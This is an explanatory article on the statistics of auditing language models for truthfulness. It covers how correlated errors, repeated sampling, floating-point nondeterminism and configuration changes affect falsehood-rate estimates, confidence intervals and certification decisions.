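# Correlated errors, random variation and configuration effects in audits of AI truthfulness

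## What a truthfulness audit measures and why its answers are not independent

A truthfulness audit measures how often a language model gives false answers. The auditor draws a set of prompts, which are questions or requests like those users type, and gives them to the model. Graders, who may be people or another model, mark each answer true or false. The share of false answers is the falsehood rate. The auditor compares this rate with a limit, say 5%, and a system below it may earn a certificate.

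*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) first proposed certifying AI systems in this way. Certification bodies would assess a system before its release, and adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements that somebody had challenged. In the voluntary version, a developer whose system passed could show users the certificate. The target was the "negligent falsehood", a statement that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false, so marking answers true or false is a simplification. The paper suggests two measures of a whole system: the average number of negligent falsehoods over some distribution of inputs, and the worst falsehood the system could produce, which an auditor would have to search for. It also notes that measuring the average would take many inputs. If a system states a falsehood on one input in 1,000, the auditor needs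 at least thousands.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a hypothesis test to compare a system's failure rate with a limit. The auditor starts by assuming that the system fails too often, and certifies it only if the measured failure rate is so low that an unreliable system would seldom produce it. This caps the chance of certifying a bad system by luck. The procedure also accounts for a model grader's mistakes by estimating how often the grader catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms. Even with perfect grades, however, the test is unreliable if the auditor misjudges how much evidence the answers provide.

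### The parts of an audit

An answer is one output produced for one prompt, and it is the unit the auditor grades. Evans and colleagues list other possible measures, such as falsehoods per claim, word, question or conversation, and point out that dividing by the number of claims would reward a system for padding its output with obvious truths. Counting whole answers removes that reward if the auditor has a rule for long answers, such as grading an answer false if it contains any false claim.

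A repeat is another answer to the same prompt under the same settings. Repeats can differ because models usually choose their words partly at random and the computers that run them add some variation. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an overview of research on this instability, notes that evaluators often treat language models as if the same input always gave the same output. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls a single attempt at a test item a "trial" and recommends several trials per item in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

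A session is one conversation. Later answers in a session can depend on earlier ones, so the fifth reply may repeat a mistake from the second.

The configuration is everything besides the user's prompt that shapes an answer. It includes the model version and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's prompt. It also includes the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). Other parts are web search and other tools, memory of earlier conversations, and the software that serves the model. A falsehood rate always applies to some population of prompts under some configuration, even when a report omits both.

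The auditor sees only a sample from that population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and this is the natural view for a certificate, since nobody cares about the particular 200 prompts that happened to come up. Another draw would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error measures the usual size of that chance variation. For n independent answers of which a share p are false, it is

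√(p(1 − p)/n).

The rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If one drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate (Anglin, 2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*). This simple formula is unreliable when errors are rare or samples are small, and better ones exist, but it is good enough to show what goes wrong when answers depend on each other.

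### Two thousand answers or two hundred

Suppose an auditor draws 200 prompts at random, collects 10 answers to each, and finds 80 false answers among the 2,000. The falsehood rate is 4%, and the limit is 5%.

If every prompt carries the same 4% risk of a false answer, and whether one repeat is false doesn't affect the next, the audit has 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. The standard error is then 0.44 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 3.1% to 4.9%. The system passes, with the whole interval under the limit.

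In another case, the model gets eight prompts wrong all ten times and the other 192 right all ten times. That is again 80 false answers, or 4%, but the nine repeats of each prompt added no information. The auditor effectively has 200 results, eight of them false. The standard error is therefore 1.39 percentage points and the interval runs from 1.3% to 6.7%, so a true rate of 6% would be plausible.

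The published figure would be the same in both cases, and so would the interval if the auditor put n = 2,000 into the formula. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology, makes a related criticism of researchers who count repeated outputs of one model as if they came from separate human participants.

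Most audits will lie somewhere between the two worlds, and the intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures where. It is the correlation between the errors of two answers in the same cluster, which is a group of answers whose errors tend to occur together. Here each prompt's ten repeats form a cluster. A value of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means all answers in a cluster get the same verdict. Anglin equivalently defines ρ as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters.

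For true/false grades, ρ also determines how often false answers recur. If a randomly chosen answer is false, the chance that another repeat of the same prompt is also false is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall falsehood rate. With a falsehood rate of 4%, that chance is 4% when ρ is 0 and 52% when ρ is 0.5. If the model answers 16 of the 200 prompts falsely half the time and the rest never, the overall rate is 4% and ρ is about 0.48. A model can therefore give inconsistent answers to its weak prompts and still produce strongly correlated errors, because the errors are concentrated in the same few prompts.

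### The design effect

The cost of this correlation follows from the variance of a sum. Score each answer 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true. A single score has variance σ² = p(1 − p), and two scores from the same cluster have covariance ρσ². A cluster of m answers contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders, so

variance of a cluster's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

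If the auditor drew the prompts independently, the variances of the cluster totals simply add up. Dividing the grand total by the number of answers n then gives

variance of the falsehood rate = (σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) states the same expression for a single cluster. If the answers were independent, the variance would be σ²/n, so the bracket, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. This factor is called the design effect. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term in the 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* for a similar problem. Interviewing many people in a few neighbourhoods is cheap, but neighbours resemble each other, so a thousand such interviews give less information than a thousand spread over the country.

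Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would have been equally precise. The standard error, and with it the width of the interval, grows by the square root of the design effect. For the audit with 200 prompts, 10 answers each and a rate of 4%, the figures are:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
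|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 3.1% to 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,053 | 2.8% to 5.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 615 | 2.5% to 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 364 | 2.0% to 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 220 | 1.4% to 6.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 1.3% to 6.7% |

Even a small correlation can change the decision. At a ρ of about 0.04, the upper end of the interval reaches the 5% limit. Researchers have found much higher values in practice. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), for example, reports values from 0.59 to 0.95 across repeated runs of a coding test.

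*Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models that draw on sources name individual people, provides a real example of about the same size as the invented one. It uses 2,400 answers, an average of 20 per prompt. Although the correlation within prompts is only 0.258, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carry about as much information as 407 independent answers. The answers to each prompt came from several models, so they are not strictly repeats, but the calculation is the same whatever the reason answers to one prompt resemble each other.

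*GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, is near the upper end of the scale. It runs each of 225 short scenarios 30 times at temperature 0, where the runs barely differ. Treating the runs as independent would raise the sample from 225 to 6,750 and make the standard error about 5.5 times too small. That factor is the square root of 30, the value the formula gives when ρ is 1. *GYROval* therefore combines the runs of each scenario into one proportion before doing any statistics.

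The formula also limits how much repeating a prompt can add. As the number of repeats grows, the effective sample size from one prompt approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes the same limit for models that classify the same item repeatedly. On one of its data sets, ten such classifications carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. With 200 prompts and a ρ of 0.5, an audit cannot exceed 400 effective answers, however many times each prompt is repeated.

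Repeats still show how steady the model is on each prompt, which is sometimes what an auditor needs to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) shows how to break the variation in test results into components. NIST, the US standards institute that published the report, explains the underlying distinction between a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test and its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. If every repeat agrees, the auditor knows that the falsehood rate on these 200 prompts is 4%. All the remaining uncertainty is about the prompts the auditor did not draw, which are the ones users will type.

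The short formula assumes that clusters are equal in size, though Anglin notes that the average size works reasonably well when they are not. It also assumes, less safely, that clusters are independent. Ten prompts about the same drug may fail together because the model has one fact wrong, in which case even 200 is too high a count. Adjusting for repeats doesn't correct for this less visible kind of clustering. The questions in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, are all different, but an average of about 45 derive from each underlying rule. Grouping them by rule reduces the set to the equivalent of about 130 independent questions and raises the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

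### Precision and scope

Everything so far concerns precision, meaning how closely the sample estimates the falsehood rate under one configuration. A certificate also raises a question of scope that no confidence interval covers, which is whether the rate holds under any other configuration.

Suppose the auditor tested the model without web search, and the operator switches search on a month later. The true rate might fall to 2%, or it might climb to 8% because the model starts repeating errors from bad web pages. The audit's interval is still correct for the system without search. Collecting 100 times as many prompts would have made that interval much narrower, but it would not have helped estimate the new rate. *From Prompts to Constructs* makes the same point about psychological experiments, in which response patterns shift with temperature, prompt changes and model updates, so results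 under one configuration may be a poor guide to another.

For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to test under conditions as close to real use as practical and to record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings. Its guide mentions that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. An auditor therefore cannot identify the tested system by the model's name alone.

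Evans and colleagues describe the same problem for institutions that certify AI systems. A certifier has to be able to guarantee that the system in use is the one that passed, but in 2021 Evans and colleagues knew of no general technical way for a user to verify this remotely without trusting some part of the hardware or software. Their fallback was occasional inspection, with developers losing the certificate if they had deployed a different system. But even an honest developer can make the two systems differ with an ordinary edit to the system prompt, and an auditor has to test the edited system to find out whether the change affects the falsehood rate.

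The difference between precision and scope affects how an auditor should spend the budget. Suppose the audit of 200 prompts, with a ρ of 0.5, can pay for another 2,000 answers. Ten more repeats of each prompt under the same configuration would raise the effective sample size only from 364 to 381, and the margin of error would stay at about 2 points. Running each prompt ten times with search switched on would use the same number of answers and give early evidence of whether the 4% figure holds in that configuration.

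## Why the same prompt can get different answers

Most of the variation between repeats of a prompt comes from the random choice of words, which is deliberate. The rest comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which changes with the load on the server, the type of chip and the software version. An auditor can't remove this variation by turning off the random word choice.

### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ and the vocabulary has K tokens, the probability of token i at temperature T is

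pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)].

The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and only three tokens are possible: Canberra with a score of 2, Sydney with 1 and Melbourne with 0. At a temperature of 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probability of Canberra is 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. Other temperatures give different probabilities from the same scores:

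| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Lowering the temperature moves probability towards the top-scoring token without changing the ranking. With Canberra at 2 and Sydney at 1, this makes the correct answer more likely. If the scores were swapped, the model would be wrong more often, so the effect on a whole audit depends on the mix of prompts.

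At a temperature of exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software usually treats this setting as an instruction to take the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. On most servers, identical prompts still don't produce identical answers, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw.

### Rounding and shared servers

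Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. They round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

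A model's scores come from very long sums of this kind. The main reason answers vary is that servers process requests from several users together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics chip (GPU) can work through a whole sum alone. When it is small, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, may split one sum across several cores to keep them busy and add the partial totals afterwards. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The answer to an auditor's prompt can thus depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment, although no information passes between their requests. Another common explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish their shares of a sum in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found this inadequate, since a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the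 same result each time.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so a grader would mark both true. Variation in verdicts is what matters in a truthfulness audit, and a count of distinct texts can greatly exaggerate it.

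Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change a greedy choice only if two tokens are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined token probabilities by running questions 50 times, in batches of different sizes, on four models and four types of GPU. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably. The pattern was much the same for every model and GPU type.

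Rounding affects a token's probability most when that probability is near 50%, because of how the softmax function converts scores into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the probability p of one depends on the difference between their scores, and a small change δ in that difference moves p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 99% by only 0.1. Most tokens in an answer are nearly certain, such as the second half of a long word, so rounding has no visible effect on them. But when a model has no firm answer to a factual question, two names or dates may well have mid-range probabilities at the token that decides whether the answer is true. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run could show how sensitive an answer is to rounding, which would save the auditor many repeat runs where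 the provider reveals those probabilities.

At higher temperatures, the same variation slightly shifts the odds of each draw. It is harder to notice because the answers differ anyway.

### Precision, chips and software versions

The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that uses seven bits for the digits of a number. Another 16-bit format, float16, uses ten, and the 32-bit float32 uses 23. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed only the batch size for three small models under greedy decoding. In bfloat16, the first generated token changed for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token the two runs differed for 25% of inputs. The figures for float16 were 0.4% and 3.6%, and in float32 no token changed.

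These differences can grow larger in long answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models of seven or eight billion parameters under greedy decoding. They used 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. For one of these, in bfloat16, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Both standard deviations were zero in float32.

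The accuracy result looks large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the much larger MATH500 test, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points, even though the text of more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere between set-ups. Most of those divergences must have either left the answer's correctness unchanged or cancelled each other out. A standard deviation of one point could still matter for a system with a measured falsehood rate of 4% and a limit of 5%, but short factual answers may vary less than mathematical reasoning because they have far fewer tokens at which to diverge.

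No batch size clearly produces the least variation. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with small batches, whereas Fu and colleagues found that they varied more with large ones. Their set-ups differed (Fu and colleagues used a single GPU), and neither tested the very large models that many audits would cover.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is closer to a truthfulness audit. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, gave 35 open-weight models sets of documents and asked questions about them. Some were trap questions about people or details that the documents never mention, and a model's fabrication rate is the share of these it answered anyway. For seven models at temperature 0, Roig compared two GPU platforms, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X. Overall accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points on average and by at most 0.94. Changing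 the temperature on one platform had a larger effect, so Roig concludes that the choice of hardware doesn't meaningfully affect results.

That conclusion is fair for choosing chips but less reassuring for certification. Fabrication rates differed more than accuracy did, by up to 2.58 points. One model, GLM 4.5 Air, fabricated answers to 5.70% of the trap questions on the H200 and 3.37% on the MI300X, so it would have failed a 5% limit on the first platform and passed on the second. The chips may not have caused this difference. Another model's rates on two servers with the same H200 chips were 24.01% and 21.63%, a gap almost as wide as the largest one between platforms, and Roig attributes both gaps to noise between runs. But an auditor who tested on only one server could not detect such a gap.

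DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate on the MI300X was exactly 14.38% at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, while on the H200 it rose with temperature from 6.35% to 8.43%. Roig suspects the widely used serving software vLLM. The MI300X servers ran a version built in October 2025, and the H200 servers ran one downloaded that December. Because the chip and the software both differed, the comparison can't show which was responsible. The anomaly disappeared when Roig gave the model longer sets of documents, and no other model showed anything similar. If Roig is right, a difference of about two months in software versions roughly doubled the fabrication rate of an unchanged model, which is a good reason to record the version.

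### Fixed seeds and deterministic servers

Sampling gets its random draws from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. An auditor can therefore repeat the draws by fixing the seed. Rounding can still shift the probabilities, however, and one changed token alters the input for all later ones. Some commercial services accept a seed but, as Hydari and Iqbal note, promise only a best effort at repeatable answers, because the underlying systems can change.

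Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of the batch by adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' Feynman completions were identical. These kernels are slower because they don't use the shortcuts that suit each batch size. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved version.

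Other developers soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another popular serving program. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average. It also accepts a seed for each request, which makes answers above temperature 0 repeatable too. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging. It did not yet work for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, or for models spread over more than two GPUs.

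By September 2026, the production software of vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek included related modes, according to *Vosti* (2026). The slowdown on a busy shared server can be much larger than in these early tests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic treatment forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels took up to 36 times as long as standard ones for matrix multiplication alone.

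Newer designs are meant to keep the fast kernels. *LLM-42* lets the model generate text at full speed, then checks it in a fixed-shape computation and goes back wherever the two outputs differ. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch at a constant size so that the standard kernels always add in the same order, but it wastes computing power when few requests are running. An auditor who controls the hardware can also use float32, which takes roughly twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between set-ups.

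Batch-invariant kernels make answers repeatable only on the same hardware and software. Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or software version may give a different result, though that result will also be repeatable. An auditor who reaches a model through a provider's service usually can't choose the kernels. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend sampling at a temperature above zero, running the test several times and publishing the average with error bars. They advise float32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run.

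### What a reproduced answer proves

If a second auditor gets the same answer from the same prompt, the first auditor probably reported it correctly, which helps when somebody disputes a particular answer. The answer can still be false. If a model gives Sydney its highest score when asked for Australia's capital, it will name Sydney every time on a perfectly deterministic server.

A fixed seed can also hide errors. With the original scores for the Australian question and a temperature of 1, the model names Sydney in about a quarter of its answers. If the auditor uses the same seed for all ten repeats on a deterministic server, the ten answers will be identical, perhaps all Canberra. Using a different seed for each repeat, and recording it, would reveal the variation and still let someone else regenerate every answer.

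Reproducibility does not make the falsehood rate more precise. On a deterministic server at temperature 0, all repeats of a prompt get the same text, so the auditor can stop after one answer per prompt. If a second team reran the audit of 200 prompts on an identical server, it would find the same rate of 4%, but the interval around that rate would be no narrower because both teams used the same prompts.

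## Which answers tend to be wrong together

Answers tend to be wrong together when they depend on the same thing, such as a fact the model has wrong or an earlier reply in the same conversation. This dependence is rarely visible in the text of the answers, so the auditor has to record what the answers have in common, then measure whether answers that share something are also wrong together.

### Finding the clusters

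The first step comes before the audit begins, because the auditor can't group answers by information that nobody recorded. Each answer needs identifiers for everything it might share with another:

| What two answers may share | Identifiers to record |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Prompt number, repeat number, seed |
| The question, in other words or another language | Number of the underlying question, wording, language |
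| A fact or source | Fact needed for the answer, document behind the reference answer |
| The answer itself, if the auditor grades single claims | Answer number, position of the claim, source it cites |
| The conversation | Session number, turn, opening prompt, user account if memory is on |
| The grader | Grader's model version, grading instructions, verdict number |

After grading, the auditor computes ρ for each identifier. For a simpler, rough estimate, the auditor can take each false answer about a drug, for example, and check how often the other answers about the same drug are false. If the rate is 4%, the same as in the whole audit, a false answer about a drug doesn't make other answers about it more likely to be false. If the rate is 30%, ρ is roughly (0.30 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or 0.27.

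Identifiers often nest, with repeats belonging to wordings and wordings to questions. The auditor should then group answers by the outermost level, here the question, because the total for a question already reflects every correlation among its answers. An audit with 40 questions, five wordings of each and ten repeats of each wording has 2,000 answers but only 40 clusters.

If the audit found only a few dozen false answers, its estimate of ρ is very uncertain, so a low estimate is a poor reason to drop a grouping. Ignoring a relevant grouping makes the interval too narrow, while including an irrelevant one does little harm as long as there are plenty of groups.

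### Calculating ρ

Let pᵢ be the error rate of prompt i, meaning the share of false answers the model would give if the auditor repeated that prompt forever. Two repeats of the prompt are both false with probability pᵢ². Averaged over all prompts, this is p² + Var(pᵢ), where p is the overall falsehood rate and Var(pᵢ) is the variance of the error rates. If errors were unrelated, the figure would be p² alone, so Var(pᵢ) is the covariance between two repeats. Dividing it by the variance of a single true/false score gives

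ρ = Var(pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)].

The correlation therefore depends on how unevenly the errors are spread over the prompts.

Suppose that, of 200 prompts, the model always answers 2 falsely, answers 12 falsely half the time, and never answers the other 186 falsely. Then

p = (2 × 1 + 12 × 0.5)/200 = 0.04

mean of pᵢ² = (2 × 1 + 12 × 0.25)/200 = 0.025

Var(pᵢ) = 0.025 − 0.04² = 0.0234

ρ = 0.0234/(0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.61.

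With ten answers per prompt, the design effect is about 6.5, so 2,000 answers give about as much information as 308 independent ones. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1.8% to 6.2%.

In a real audit, pᵢ is unknown. The auditor sees only p̂ᵢ, the share of false answers among R repeats, and chance makes these shares more spread out than the true rates. A prompt with an error rate of one half can easily produce three false answers in ten, or seven. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* gives an estimator that removes this extra spread:

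W = average over prompts of [R/(R − 1)] p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)

B = s² − W/R

estimated ρ = B/(B + W).

Here s² is the sample variance of the observed shares. W estimates the variance between repeats of the same prompt, W/R is the part of s² that comes from chance, and B is the remainder, attributed to real differences between prompts. If B is negative, the auditor can set it to zero.

Suppose the 12 uncertain prompts produce 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 false answers out of ten. Then s² is 0.0250, W is 0.0150 and B is 0.0235, so ρ is again 0.61. Using s² without the correction would give 0.65. With only two repeats per prompt, the uncorrected figure would average about 0.80.

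The estimator needs at least two repeats, and additional repeats help only a little. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* applied it to a coding test, where two or three runs on half the problems predicted the ρ of the other half to within about 0.1 on average. A truthfulness audit with the same number of prompts will usually estimate ρ less accurately, because fewer prompts produce errors. The coding models failed between an eighth and two thirds of the problems, whereas only 14 of the 200 prompts in the example produce any false answers. If the model had answered the two hopeless prompts correctly, the false-answer rate would be 3% and ρ would be 0.48.

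Another approach is to fit a beta-binomial model, which treats the error rates as draws from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The mean error rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). According to *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the fit is sensitive when both parameters are far below 1. In the example they are about 0.03 and 0.61, so the simpler estimator is a safer first choice.

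The same formulas work for other clusters. If the auditor groups questions by fact, pᵢ is the error rate over all questions about fact i, and R is the number of those questions, each answered once.

### Repeats of one prompt

All repeated answers to a question come from the same trained model, which gives the same tokens high scores each time. If it scores a wrong date far above the others, random sampling will hardly ever produce the right one.

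In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied "self-consistent errors", wrong answers that a model repeats when it is sampled again. When a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and used software to test whether all 16 meant the same. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

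If that pattern holds generally, a better model has a lower falsehood rate and a higher ρ, because its remaining errors are the ones that recur. An auditor who reuses an old model's ρ for its successor would then overestimate the precision of the new audit. Tan and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from the later stage of training on example answers.

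A definition that counts only identical errors as consistent is too narrow for an audit. A model that gives a different wrong date every time would be classed as inconsistent, even though all its answers are false, so the audit would miss some of the prompts with an error rate near 1.

The Qwen and Llama models date from 2024. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and each answer was scored for quality from 1 to 10. The estimated variance in score between answers to the same question was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.24 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.08 for GPT-5.2, and zero to three decimal places for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two answers with the same quality score can still differ in truth, but the lower variance in the newer models agrees with the results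 on self-consistent errors.

ρ also depends on the choice of prompts, so an auditor can't simply reuse a value from an audit with a different set. Leaving aside the variance due to graders, differences between questions account for 79% to 100% of the variance in those MT-Bench scores. On MindEval, a set of 50 simulated mental-health conversations, the corresponding range is about 25% to 71%. The MindEval scenarios differ much less in difficulty, so repeats of the same scenario are less correlated.

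In the coding study, the median ρ was 0.74 at a temperature of 0.3, and nearly 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs. A similar percentage in a truthfulness audit would be weak evidence of correlation, because 82% of prompts would produce five true answers even if each answer had an independent 4% chance of being false. The evidence for correlation is that false answers recur on the same prompts.

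In *Who Gets Named*, answers to the same prompt had a correlation (ρ) of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. This ρ is probably too low for an audit of one system, because the answers to each prompt came from four models, which named individuals at rates from 9.3% to 38.0%. These differences between models lowered the correlation, and repeated answers from a single model would probably have agreed more.

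Agreement between repeats can't replace grading, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time. Tan and colleagues tested a method that flags likely errors when a model's answers differ in meaning. The probability that it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A second model is more useful for catching self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases.

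### Paraphrases and translations

A paraphrase requires the same knowledge as the original question, so a model that has the fact wrong will usually fail both. But the new wording changes the input, which can change the answer when two candidates are almost equally likely. Errors are therefore likely to coincide less often across paraphrases than across repeats of the same wording, but far more often than across unrelated questions.

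*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives some idea of the size of the effect. In its experiment, two small OpenAI models chose the better of two answers under two sets of grading instructions with the same meaning. Over 20 trials per question, changing the wording reversed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. The other 75% stayed the same, so five wordings of a question provide more information than five repeats but much less than five new questions.

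Translations can differ more, because a model may have learned about a subject from different texts in each language, or may find different pages when it searches. *Who Gets Named* includes nine prompts in both English and a local language. The models named an individual in 36.7% of the English answers and 15.6% of the local-language answers, although with so few pairs the gap could be chance (p = 0.074 after allowing for clustering). Even if the error rate is higher in Polish throughout, the questions that are hardest in English may also be the hardest in Polish, so errors in the two versions can still be correlated. The auditor should therefore group translations by question and report the error rate for each language separately.

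### Questions that share a fact or source

If a model is wrong about a drug's maximum dose, it may fail a question about the dose, another about overdose symptoms and a third about a patient who takes two tablets too many. The prompts are worded differently, so a search for similar wording could miss the link. Auditors can find it more reliably if, when choosing the prompts, they record which fact each answer depends on.

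Reference answers taken from the same document can also be wrong together. If the document is out of date, the auditor will mark several correct answers false, or several false ones correct. Prompts that a language model has written from a set of documents need particular care, since one document may supply many of them.

Suppose 200 prompts cover 50 drugs, with four questions about each, and the correlation between questions about the same drug is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 105 independent ones, even before the auditor accounts for repeats. The effective sample size fell much more for the maintenance questions in *DiagnosticIQ*, which had about 45 questions per rule. If a system uses search, its errors may also be correlated in ways that no list of facts can predict, because one bad web page may mislead it on several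 questions.

### Claims within one answer

Some audits grade each claim in a long answer, but these claims often rest on the same premise. If a model invents a court case, its sentences about the judge, the ruling and the later appeals will all be false.

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with models about law, research and medicine, required the models to cite sources, and checked up to five claims from each reply. They counted a claim as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not fully support it. For each model and subject, 100 conversations gave up to 1,500 claims, which Fan and colleagues describe as enough for a reliable estimate.

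The 1,500 claims amount to between 100 and 1,500 independent observations. If any two claims from the same conversation had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,500 would carry as much information as 625 independent claims. At a correlation of 0.2, that number would fall to 395. Some of this dependence is visible in the citations. In the legal conversations, 1,267 claims by GPT-5.2 without reasoning cited 647 different sources, so each source was cited for about two claims on average.

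Counting whole answers, as in the audit of 200 prompts, avoids correlation between claims. An auditor can still report a rate per claim, but should group the claims by answer, or by session if the answers belong to conversations.

### Turns of one session

In a conversation, the model receives its own earlier replies along with each new question. A false statement in the first reply becomes part of the input for the second, and both the user's follow-up and the model's next reply may build on it.

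Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose in later turns for law, research and medicine. Rates fell in coding because the conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow to a specific fix. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to errors carried forward, some of which they traced directly. In research conversations, between 4% (DeepSeek-Reasoner) and 20% (GPT-5.2) of the incorrect references that models gave in the first turn reappeared later. Most did not reappear, so repeated references can explain only part of the problem.

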